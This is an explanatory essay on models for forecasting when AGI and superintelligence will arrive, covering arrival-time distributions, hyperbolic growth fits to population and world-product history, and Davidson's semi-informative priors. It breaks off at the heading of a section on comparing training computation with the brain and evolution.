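# Models of when superintelligence will arrive and how fast AI will grow

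## What these models try to predict

AI forecasters try to estimate when AI systems will match or surpass human abilities, and how quickly those systems will improve before and after that point. Their methods range from surveys of researchers to equations borrowed from economics, and much of the work appears on blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than in academic journals. Predicted dates have moved a long way in a few years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates.

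The best-known argument behind these forecasts comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century.

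Good's predicted date was wrong, but his argument about machines designing machines didn't depend on it. The argument also didn't specify how fast the machines would improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good's explosion implicitly needs a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. If each machine takes longer to design than the last, or adds less, the chain may produce steady improvement with no explosion, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

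Forecasts of AI often conflate three questions: when a milestone will arrive, how fast capability will grow before and after it, and what process will produce the growth. Good described a process and guessed at a date, but didn't estimate how fast capability would grow. A researcher who extends a line on a graph estimates the speed but doesn't explain what causes the growth.

### Milestones

A predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the term. AGI usually means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as humans do. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence.

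Definitions of AGI share that core but vary a great deal. Sarma and colleagues list eight of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, without any comparison to human ability. "High-level machine intelligence" has been used both for AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person and for machines that outperform humans at every task. Such differences in wording can move survey answers by decades.

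The term "AGI" gets vaguer as AGI gets closer. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord mentions a recent *Nature* article arguing that existing AI already counts as AGI. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but concedes that the matter is debatable. Two people who agree about what every AI system can do may therefore date AGI differently, one to 2026 and the other to 2035.

Forecasters can also be predicting different stages of the same technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity across manufacturing lagged the first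 adoption by two to four decades. That lag is probably a poor guide to software, which can spread almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch), but the stages still happen at different times.

Forecasts from one group, the AI Futures Project, show how much the choice of milestone matters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They gave AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The gap between the two forecasts implies a view of how fast AI will progress from the first milestone to the second.

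Takeoff has a starting date and a length, and new evidence can change the forecast for either. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the same takeoff would start later and last about one and a half times as long, running from late 2027 to mid-2029.

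### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecast is an arrival-time distribution, which assigns a probability to each date on which AI might reach a stated milestone. The median is the date by which AI has a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. The tail is the probability spread thinly over distant years, and it often includes some chance that AI never reaches the milestone.

Forethought's essay reproduces such a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own distribution, for a somewhat different milestone, was even broader, with a median of 2038 and a middle 80% from 3 to 100 years away.

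No single year can summarize a distribution with that shape, and the choice of year can badly mislead readers. When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. Many media outlets still reported 2027 as a precise prediction.

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for AI's arrival is a constant 10% a year, the chance that it arrives within five years is 41%. This is less than the 50% you would get by adding the yearly rates, because each year's 10% applies only to the cases in which AI has not already arrived.

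Real forecasts rarely have a constant hazard. Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026 put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. If the current term ends without the milestone, 72% of the original probability remains, and 35 of those 72 points fall in the next term, so the hazard there is 49%. If that term also passes, 37 points remain and the hazard for the following term is 13 out of 37, or 35%. The current term had less than three years left to run, so a fairer comparison uses yearly rates, which come to roughly 11%, 15% and 10%. The hazard rises and then falls. Someone who holds this distribution expects the next several years to be unusually dangerous or promising, and would take a long wait as a sign that the problem is harder than it looked. (Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, as the November forecast shows.)

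The tail also explains why the mean, the probability-weighted average date, can be much later than the median. Take an invented forecast with a 60% chance of AGI in 4 years, a 30% chance in 15 years and a 10% chance in 200 years. The median is 4 years and the mean is about 27, mostly because of the 200-year case. Changing 200 years to 400 would raise the mean to about 47 years without changing the median. If the last 10% stands for "never", the mean is infinite or undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem and guesses that most people who quote a timeline have the median in mind. The post also mentions a conditional mean, which counts only the cases where AGI arrives. In the invented forecast, excluding the "never" case gives a conditional mean of under 8 years, which doesn't reflect the 10% chance that AGI never arrives.

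### How capability might grow

A date says little about the path on either side of it. For that a forecaster needs a rule that connects the present level of capability to the rate of further gains, and the usual starting point is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent, which Ord writes as r. The exponent measures returns, meaning how much the speed of improvement changes when capability doubles.

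With p = 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of gain. This is exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time. With p between 0 and 1, returns decrease and growth is slower than exponential. At p = ½, for example, doubling capability speeds up progress by only 41%, and A eventually grows roughly as the square of time. At p = 0, better AI does not speed up progress, and A grows linearly.

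When p is above 1, returns are increasing. At p = 2, doubling capability makes progress four times as fast. Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt). Capability reaches 2 at kt = 1/2, 4 at kt = 3/4 and 8 at kt = 7/8, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. At kt = 1 the formula gives infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, the best-known kind of singular growth. Some equations outside this family grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date.

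Doubling times make the three cases easier to compare. Suppose capability doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, and the first doubling takes six months.

| | Each doubling 20% longer | Constant | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for two doublings | 13.2 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Months for five doublings | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| Months for ten doublings | 156 | 60 | 27 |
| Length of the tenth doubling, in months | 31 | 6 | 0.8 |
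| Growth exponent p | 0.74 | 1 | 1.32 |

After two doublings the three paths are less than three months apart and might be indistinguishable in noisy data. After ten, the slowing and accelerating paths are more than ten years apart. Ten further doublings would take another 80 years on the slowing path, five years on the constant one, and under three months on the accelerating one. On the accelerating path, the total time would never exceed 30 months, however many doublings followed. The exponents in the last row follow from the equation, in which each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it.

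Some theorists have rejected any p above 1 because nothing real becomes infinite. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), describes one such argument from the economics of knowledge. It requires that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only p = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that no abstract model has to hold for all time, and that a hyperbola can fit well for a while and then fail when some unmodelled factor becomes important. That seems right, since the conditions would rule out useful models for how they behave in periods nobody intends to apply them to.

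The logistic curve includes one such limiting factor. Its equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, then flattens towards K. The assumption is that returns hold up at first and then shrink to nothing, perhaps because there are only so many useful facts to discover. Early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is. The existence of a ceiling also settles little in practice. Ord notes that hyperbolic growth could eventually flatten out too, and if that happened many orders of magnitude above today's level, the hyperbola would still have described the part that mattered.

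All of this depends on how one measures A. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten however fast the underlying ability grows, and the logarithm of a quantity that grows exponentially rises in a straight line. Ord calls measuring intelligence an extremely thorny issue and observes that recent models often track the computational efficiency of AI instead.

### What "singularity" has meant

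A quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date has a singularity in the mathematical sense, but the word has caused much confusion. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In the essay *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, and insisted that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity.

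By 2010 Sandberg had counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Three dominate: accelerating technological change, which Sandberg associates with Ray Kurzweil; the intelligence explosion of Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which leads to superintelligence; and a prediction horizon, Vinge's idea of a point beyond which people today cannot foresee anything. Other meanings include the emergence of superintelligence by any route, and technology that speeds up the development of better technology. Some writers have meant a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity giving way to artificial intelligences, or a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Others have meant the midpoint of a logistic curve, where progress stops accelerating and starts to slow. In the most literal sense, the singularity is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which Sandberg says few if any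 people find plausible. Writers also disagree on whether the event would be local to one system or spread across the whole economy, and whether it would happen on the timescale of computers or of history.

Some of these events can occur without any acceleration in AI progress. Sandberg formalises a sketch of Yudkowsky's in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level while human intelligence stays fixed. People notice differences near their own level far more than differences below it, so they would see almost no progress for years, then a sudden leap as the line crossed the narrow human range. An observer could correctly recognise that machines had passed human level and still mistake this steady growth for explosive growth.

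Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, concluded that the most solid finding across the growth models was that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. Growth would also be extremely rapid if mental capital, the ability to do intellectual work, became cheap to copy, as it would with AI. Whether returns have been increasing is partly an empirical question, and the longest available record is that of the human population and economy.

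## Fitting one curve to the history of world growth

The best-known attempt to fit a singular curve to human history dates from 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. If population replaces capability in dA/dt = kA^p, the growth exponent p is about 2, so each doubling took half as long as the one before. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The choice of Friday 13 November was a joke. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that it was Heinz von Foerster's birthday.

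The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%, and the stated margin on the date was 5.5 years either way. The paper claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

That Friday has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The table compares the formula's values with rounded estimates of the actual population.

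| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

The date when the hyperbola stopped fitting depends on whether you check the growth rate or the total population. Sandberg puts the departure at about 1970, yet Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the curve in 1994. The two claims are compatible. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%. The actual rate then fell while the required rate kept rising, and they crossed in the 1970s. The extra people from the earlier boom kept the total above the curve for roughly two more decades, so anyone who compared only the totals in 1994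 would have thought the formula still worked.

### More people, more ideas

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans are different because they communicate, and can therefore act together against nature. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave this idea an economic form. His model, as Sandberg sets it out, has two equations:

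Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α)

dA/dt = bLA

Here Y is total output, L is population, A is technology, Y₀ and b are constants, and α lies between 0 and 1. The exponent 1 − α is below 1 because land is limited, so doubling the workforce less than doubles output. In the second equation, Kremer assumed that more people make more discoveries and that existing technology helps them. He also assumed that income per person stays at subsistence level. When technology raises output, population rises until people are as poor as before.

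Suppose α is ½. Then a 1% improvement in technology supports 1% more people. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population, so population has to grow at a percentage rate proportional to its own size. For any α the result is

dL/dt = b((1 − α)/α)L²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, almost exactly the value the 1960 fit had found without any economics. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer also estimated the exponent directly from population figures for the million years up to 1960, and got 2.22.

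The loop requires people to produce ideas that in turn lead to more people, but the second link no longer holds. Worldwide fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One common explanation, which Roodman builds into a model, is that better technology made skills more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one. Rising output then made people richer instead of more numerous. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years after millennia of accelerating world growth.

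Population growth could not have followed the hyperbola much longer anyway, because a population cannot grow by 14% a year when children take two decades to grow up. Yakovenko argues that such a curve should fail once the singularity is about a human lifetime away, and it did fail at roughly that point.

### Growth in steps

Kremer's model predicts smooth acceleration, but the same record can also look like a series of jumps in the growth rate. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses estimates of world product, the value of everything the world economy produces, over the past two million years. Its preferred model combines three exponential modes of growth.

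| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 |

In this model, a new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own fast rate until it dominates. The switch from hunting to farming was sharp because the two competed for land and labour. The industrial transition has been slow because industry and farming complemented each other, so the model dates industry's dominance to 2020.

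The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next jump were similar, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In another version of the abstract, Hanson puts the next doubling time in days. The date of the jump is much less clear. If the industrial mode had lasted only as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120.

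Two or three transitions are weak evidence for a pattern. A simpler version of Hanson's model, which adds four exponentials together, fits almost as well as the preferred version (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), but it allows the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. The preferred version has also overestimated growth since 2000. It implies that world product was doubling about every 13 years around 2010, but output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

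But the hyperbola did worse on Hanson's data. Its average error was 10%, and the best fit reached infinity in 2004. Yakovenko also finds a break, in population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE and then accelerated gently. Around 1693 it switched to a much steeper curve, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Only the period from 1700 to 2000 follows a hyperbola like the 1960 one, with a singularity in 2030. The curve that fits everything before 1700 would not reach infinity until 3130, which casts doubt on the claim about Charlemagne.

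### One curve with random shocks

Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve but let chance push history off it. In informal terms, the equation in Roodman's technical paper is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + ε

where y is gross world product, s sets the pace, δ is a constant gain or loss such as depreciation, and ε is a random shock. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate, and it equals p − 1. Fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B came out at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If y doubles, the main term rises by 46%, and each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before.

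Shocks in this model have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds up the growth that follows. When Roodman simulated 20 histories from the same starting point, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE.

Starting from actual world product in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance that no explosion ever happens at about 1 in 10^69. These numbers assume that the equation is right, and Roodman says plainly that they leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. Because the equation could be wrong, the chance of no explosion should be put far higher than 1 in 10^69.

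Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulated paths. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of those paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. That run suggests the nineteenth century broke with the past, as Hanson's account holds. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been low compared with the simulations.

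The recent misses occur because the equation predicts growth from the size of the economy, not from its recent growth rate. With B at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, world product should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but its growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. On the same curve, output in 2026 would be nearly 70% above its 2019 level, whereas growth of 3% a year, close to the recent pace, would put it 23% above.

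Roodman's defence of the curve is partly theoretical. Suppose an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, because better technology makes every worker and machine more productive. With four times as much to invest, each input can then triple, and output rises from 4 to 36. Standard growth models avoid this explosion by fixing the growth rates of technology and labour regardless of what the economy does, so they assume steady growth rather than explain it.

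An obvious objection is that ideas get harder to find. Roodman includes a parameter for this, which is negative when each advance makes the next one harder. In an illustrative version of the economy, a constant level of output is unstable if the parameter is above −9, and estimates from American data for 1930 to 2015 are near −3. But an unstable economy can also collapse. In two simulations whose starting stocks of capital, skills and technology differed by a third of a percent, one economy exploded and the other fell into permanent poverty. When Roodman added natural resources that growth could use up, the explosion turned into a crash.

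I find the theory more persuasive than the date, and the date depends on some very weak data.

### Weak data and rival curves

Before 1800, estimates of world product are mostly estimates of population. One widely used set of population estimates includes numbers that its compilers admit they occasionally pulled "out of the sky." For 10,000 BCE, Roodman multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, a standard figure for subsistence income, and the next data point is 5,000 years later. The series behind Hanson's model derives income per person from population growth by assuming a simple relation between the two. A curve fitted to such figures can't independently confirm a theory in which output and population rise together, because the people who compiled the figures already assumed that they do.

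Even good data would not determine the singularity date precisely. Yakovenko describes an earlier study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that fitted curves with singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 to population figures up to 2000. All three fit decently, because a small change in the curve's exponent made up for each ten-year shift. Only the figures after 2000 counted against the later dates, and by then population had stopped following the hyperbola. Sandberg adds that people who expect a singularity may be more inclined to look for curves that contain one.

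The recent figures are the most reliable, and they show slower population growth and fairly steady economic growth. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that a century of steady growth could be a pause in the acceleration. That is possible, but it means giving less weight to the best-measured century than to guesses about the millennia before it.

### Replacing the missing people with AI

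The case for applying this history to AI is that AI could restore the broken link between output and the number of researchers. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slowing population growth in effect cancelled the singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Output would pay for AI workers, whose ideas would raise output further, without any need for more births. AI workers could also multiply faster than people, since copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. Ord shows that such a loop is mathematically possible even when ideas get harder to find, provided that the supply of AI research labour grows with the efficiency of the AI.

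This is a good reason to take renewed acceleration seriously, but it doesn't support the 2047 date. Roodman's equation has no term for AI, and it produces that date by assuming that the old feedback never stopped. If the feedback did stop, the date of a restart would depend on when AI can do the research, and the restart would have its own speed. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use hyperbolic growth more narrowly, as a hypothesis about software. They take the growth exponent from estimates of returns to software research and warn that their dates are not forecasts.

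Steady world growth so far counts against Roodman's curve, on which the acceleration should already be visible, but much less against a new growth mode of the kind Hanson describes. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by only 6% of its previous value. Within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years. Such a transition would start as a small, very fast-growing sector inside a slow economy, and computer hardware was already doubling every one to two years when Hanson wrote. But Hanson observes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them.

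## Estimating arrival from past failures alone

Forecasting from past failures is much simpler than fitting curves to world history. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched the field, and they haven't yet succeeded. Each year of failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. With a few assumptions, a forecaster can turn that evidence into an arrival-time distribution without any theory of how AI improves.

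The mathematics comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If n trials have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is then

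1/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. It works as though you had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began.

If each year of AI research counts as a trial, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of failure is then 71/72 in the next year, 72/73 in the year after, and so on up to 80/81 in the tenth. The chance that all ten years fail is the product of these, 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 12%.

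In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson made the same calculation from the end of 2020 and got a 20% chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036, but rejected it. Laplace's rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Its results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first decade rises from 91% to 99%.

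### Choosing the inputs

A prior is a probability assigned before looking at some body of evidence. Davidson called his priors "semi-informative" because they use general knowledge about research projects but nothing about what AI systems can do. They estimate how likely AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and whose only news since then was a yearly update on how many people were working on AI, how much computation they used, and whether AGI existed yet. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

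This person first has to decide when the trials began. Failures before that date, such as the Romans' failure to build AGI, should be almost no evidence of how hard it is to build. Davidson mostly used 1956 but also tried 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. But technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weighted each year by the growth of French income per person, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the chance rose to 3.1%.

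The next choice is what counts as a trial, and a calendar year is the simplest option.

The most important choice is the probability of success on the first trial. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. He listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failed projects, he cautiously gave AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a chance below 1/130 a year, and the rate at which notable mathematical conjectures have been resolved suggested about 1/170 a year. Davidson favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

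A first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to imagining one success and 299 failures before the real trials began. After n real failures the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n), which is now 1/370. The chance that the next ten years all fail is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

The chance of success is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

Seventy years of failure have only lowered the yearly chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370, because 70 failed years are not very surprising for a project that looked likely to take centuries. This undercuts the common argument that AGI must be far away because people have failed to build it for so long. Within this framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI in the next decade well below 2.6% must have thought AGI extremely hard before research began.

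The table applies the formula to other first-trial probabilities, starting in 1956 and counting calendar years.

| First-trial probability | AGI in the first 100 years | AGI in 2021–2036, if none by 2020 | AGI in 2027–2036, if none by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
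| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The number of successes you imagine beforehand controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If you imagine half a success instead of a whole one, each failure counts double and the yearly chance becomes 1/(300 + 2n). This lowers the 4.2% figure only to 3.6%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year when a handful of people worked on AI should count less than a year when many thousands did. Davidson prefers to treat each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as a trial, instead of each year. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 then counts the same as going from a million to two million, which suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI will take.

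The choice also follows from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders new work. If φ is below 1, as the record of twentieth-century research suggests, A grows in proportion to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumed that each such increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

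To set that chance, he supposed that 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI had been growing at about 11%, judging by published papers, so he counted each year of AI research as about two and a half years of trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 160, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, about double the calendar-year result. If growth has continued at 11%, the same arithmetic from the end of 2026 gives 5% for the next decade instead of 2.6%. The estimates rise because faster growth adds future trials, while the past failures it also adds have little effect on a prior this low.

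The same scheme can use computation instead of researchers, counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single system as a trial. This requires an exchange rate between research and computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years. The computation needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total AI research roughly doubled, so Davidson's main calculation treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation.

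The largest amount of computation used for one AI system grew by nearly 18 powers of ten, from one dollar's worth in 1956 to the training of GPT-3 in 2020. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, computation would grow by just over three more powers of ten, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7%. If spending reached $100 billion, computation would grow by just over six powers of ten, and the chance would be 13%. Developers passed $100 million within a few years. When Davidson counted trials by computation, his central estimate of the chance was 15%. It was higher because he averaged in versions that used estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Some of those versions began counting trials only recently, so they included few failures.

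He then gave 30% weight to each type of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, or from 1% with more pessimistic inputs to 18% with more optimistic ones.

Such weights have to change as failures accumulate, which can produce odd results. In replies to comments on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considered someone who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule makes early success so likely that, after the failures up to 2020, this person would be over 90% sure AGI was impossible and would give it only a 1.6% chance of arriving by 2036. Lowering the rule's first-trial probability from 50% to 1% raises that chance to 6.3%, because the early failures are then weaker evidence that AGI is impossible.

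### A starting point with a very long tail

The calendar-year prior puts so much probability in the distant future that the mean waiting time is infinite. After 70 years of failure, the chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% for another 369 years, so the median date is 2395. Starting from 1956, the prior implies a one-in-three chance that AGI takes more than 600 years and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000.

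The tail is heavy because the hazard rate keeps falling. With a fixed hazard of 1/300 a year, the chance of waiting more than 10,000 years would be about 3 in 10^15. In this model, each failure is evidence that the task is harder than it seemed, so the likely remaining wait grows as failures accumulate. The tail is much longer when trials are counted in researcher-years. If the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, each doubling of total research eventually takes twice as long as the last. Davidson found a 41% chance in this case that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years.

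Those numbers are a poor basis for planning. They result from not assuming any date or amount of effort by which AGI must have arrived, and Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone with good grounds for such a limit.

Forecasters are meant to update this prior with other evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems like today's are 20 times as likely to exist when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't. The 2.6% prior has odds of 10 to 369, and multiplying by 20 gives 200 to 369, or a 35% chance. Starting from Laplace's 12%, the same evidence gives 74%. If the ratio were 200 instead of 20, the two answers would be 84% and 97%. The choice of prior therefore matters much more when the other evidence is weak.

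### When progress is visible

Davidson calculated in advance that his 8% should fall to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, because fewer years would remain and more trials would have failed. Yet AI improved a great deal in that time. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain scale mentioned earlier, but this method counts the years of both models as failures. The forecast is a poor guide on its own because it nearly halves during a period of such rapid progress.

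Davidson acknowledged leaving this evidence out. In 2021 he thought it would lower the near-term probabilities because the best systems were far from AGI, but today it would surely raise them.

Gradual progress also makes it hard to say what counts as a failure, because AI can match people at translation one year and at programming a few years later. Some people already call existing systems AGI, and by their definition the run of failures is over. The simple model also makes 1957, when researchers had barely started, the most likely single year for AGI to arrive.

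To deal with this last problem, Davidson tried treating AGI as a set of separate achievements, each with its own prior. He kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. AGI became much less likely in the early years, but its chance of arriving by 2036 rose only from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The results stay close because the model includes no information about how many achievements remain. Adding that information can change them drastically. If three independent achievements were all still missing in 2020, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 0.8% chance of completing all three by 2036.

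The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the work before publication. In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), he was more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate the median arrival date than the small probability of early arrival, which a wrongly shaped curve would distort most. Davidson answers that other reasonable curves would change the result by less than a factor of two. But he counts a curve as reasonable only if it doesn't treat arrival in the years to 2036 as unusually likely or unlikely, and evidence of rapid progress could justify treating it as unusually likely.

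The choice of reference class has an even larger effect. In the table, moving from 1/3000 to 1/50 multiplies the chance for the next decade by about 24, and Davidson drew both figures from the same class, ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build. Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with immortality, teleportation or turning lead into gold cheaply, which would lower the estimate. Davidson replies that AGI, unlike those goals, has a large, well-funded research field and broad expert agreement that it is possible. That is a fair reason to treat AGI differently, but it doesn't determine what the estimate should be. He also concedes that his range may be too low because he chose it knowing that AGI hadn't arrived by 2020.

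Defenders can still say that every forecast begins from some prior, and that this method at least exposes the assumptions to criticism. It also shows that someone who distrusts every measure of AI progress has no good reason to call AGI within a decade absurd. Davidson says the method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that anyone could do this for AGI. That doubt is weaker now, so the prior should count for less.

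## Comparing training computation with the brain and evolution

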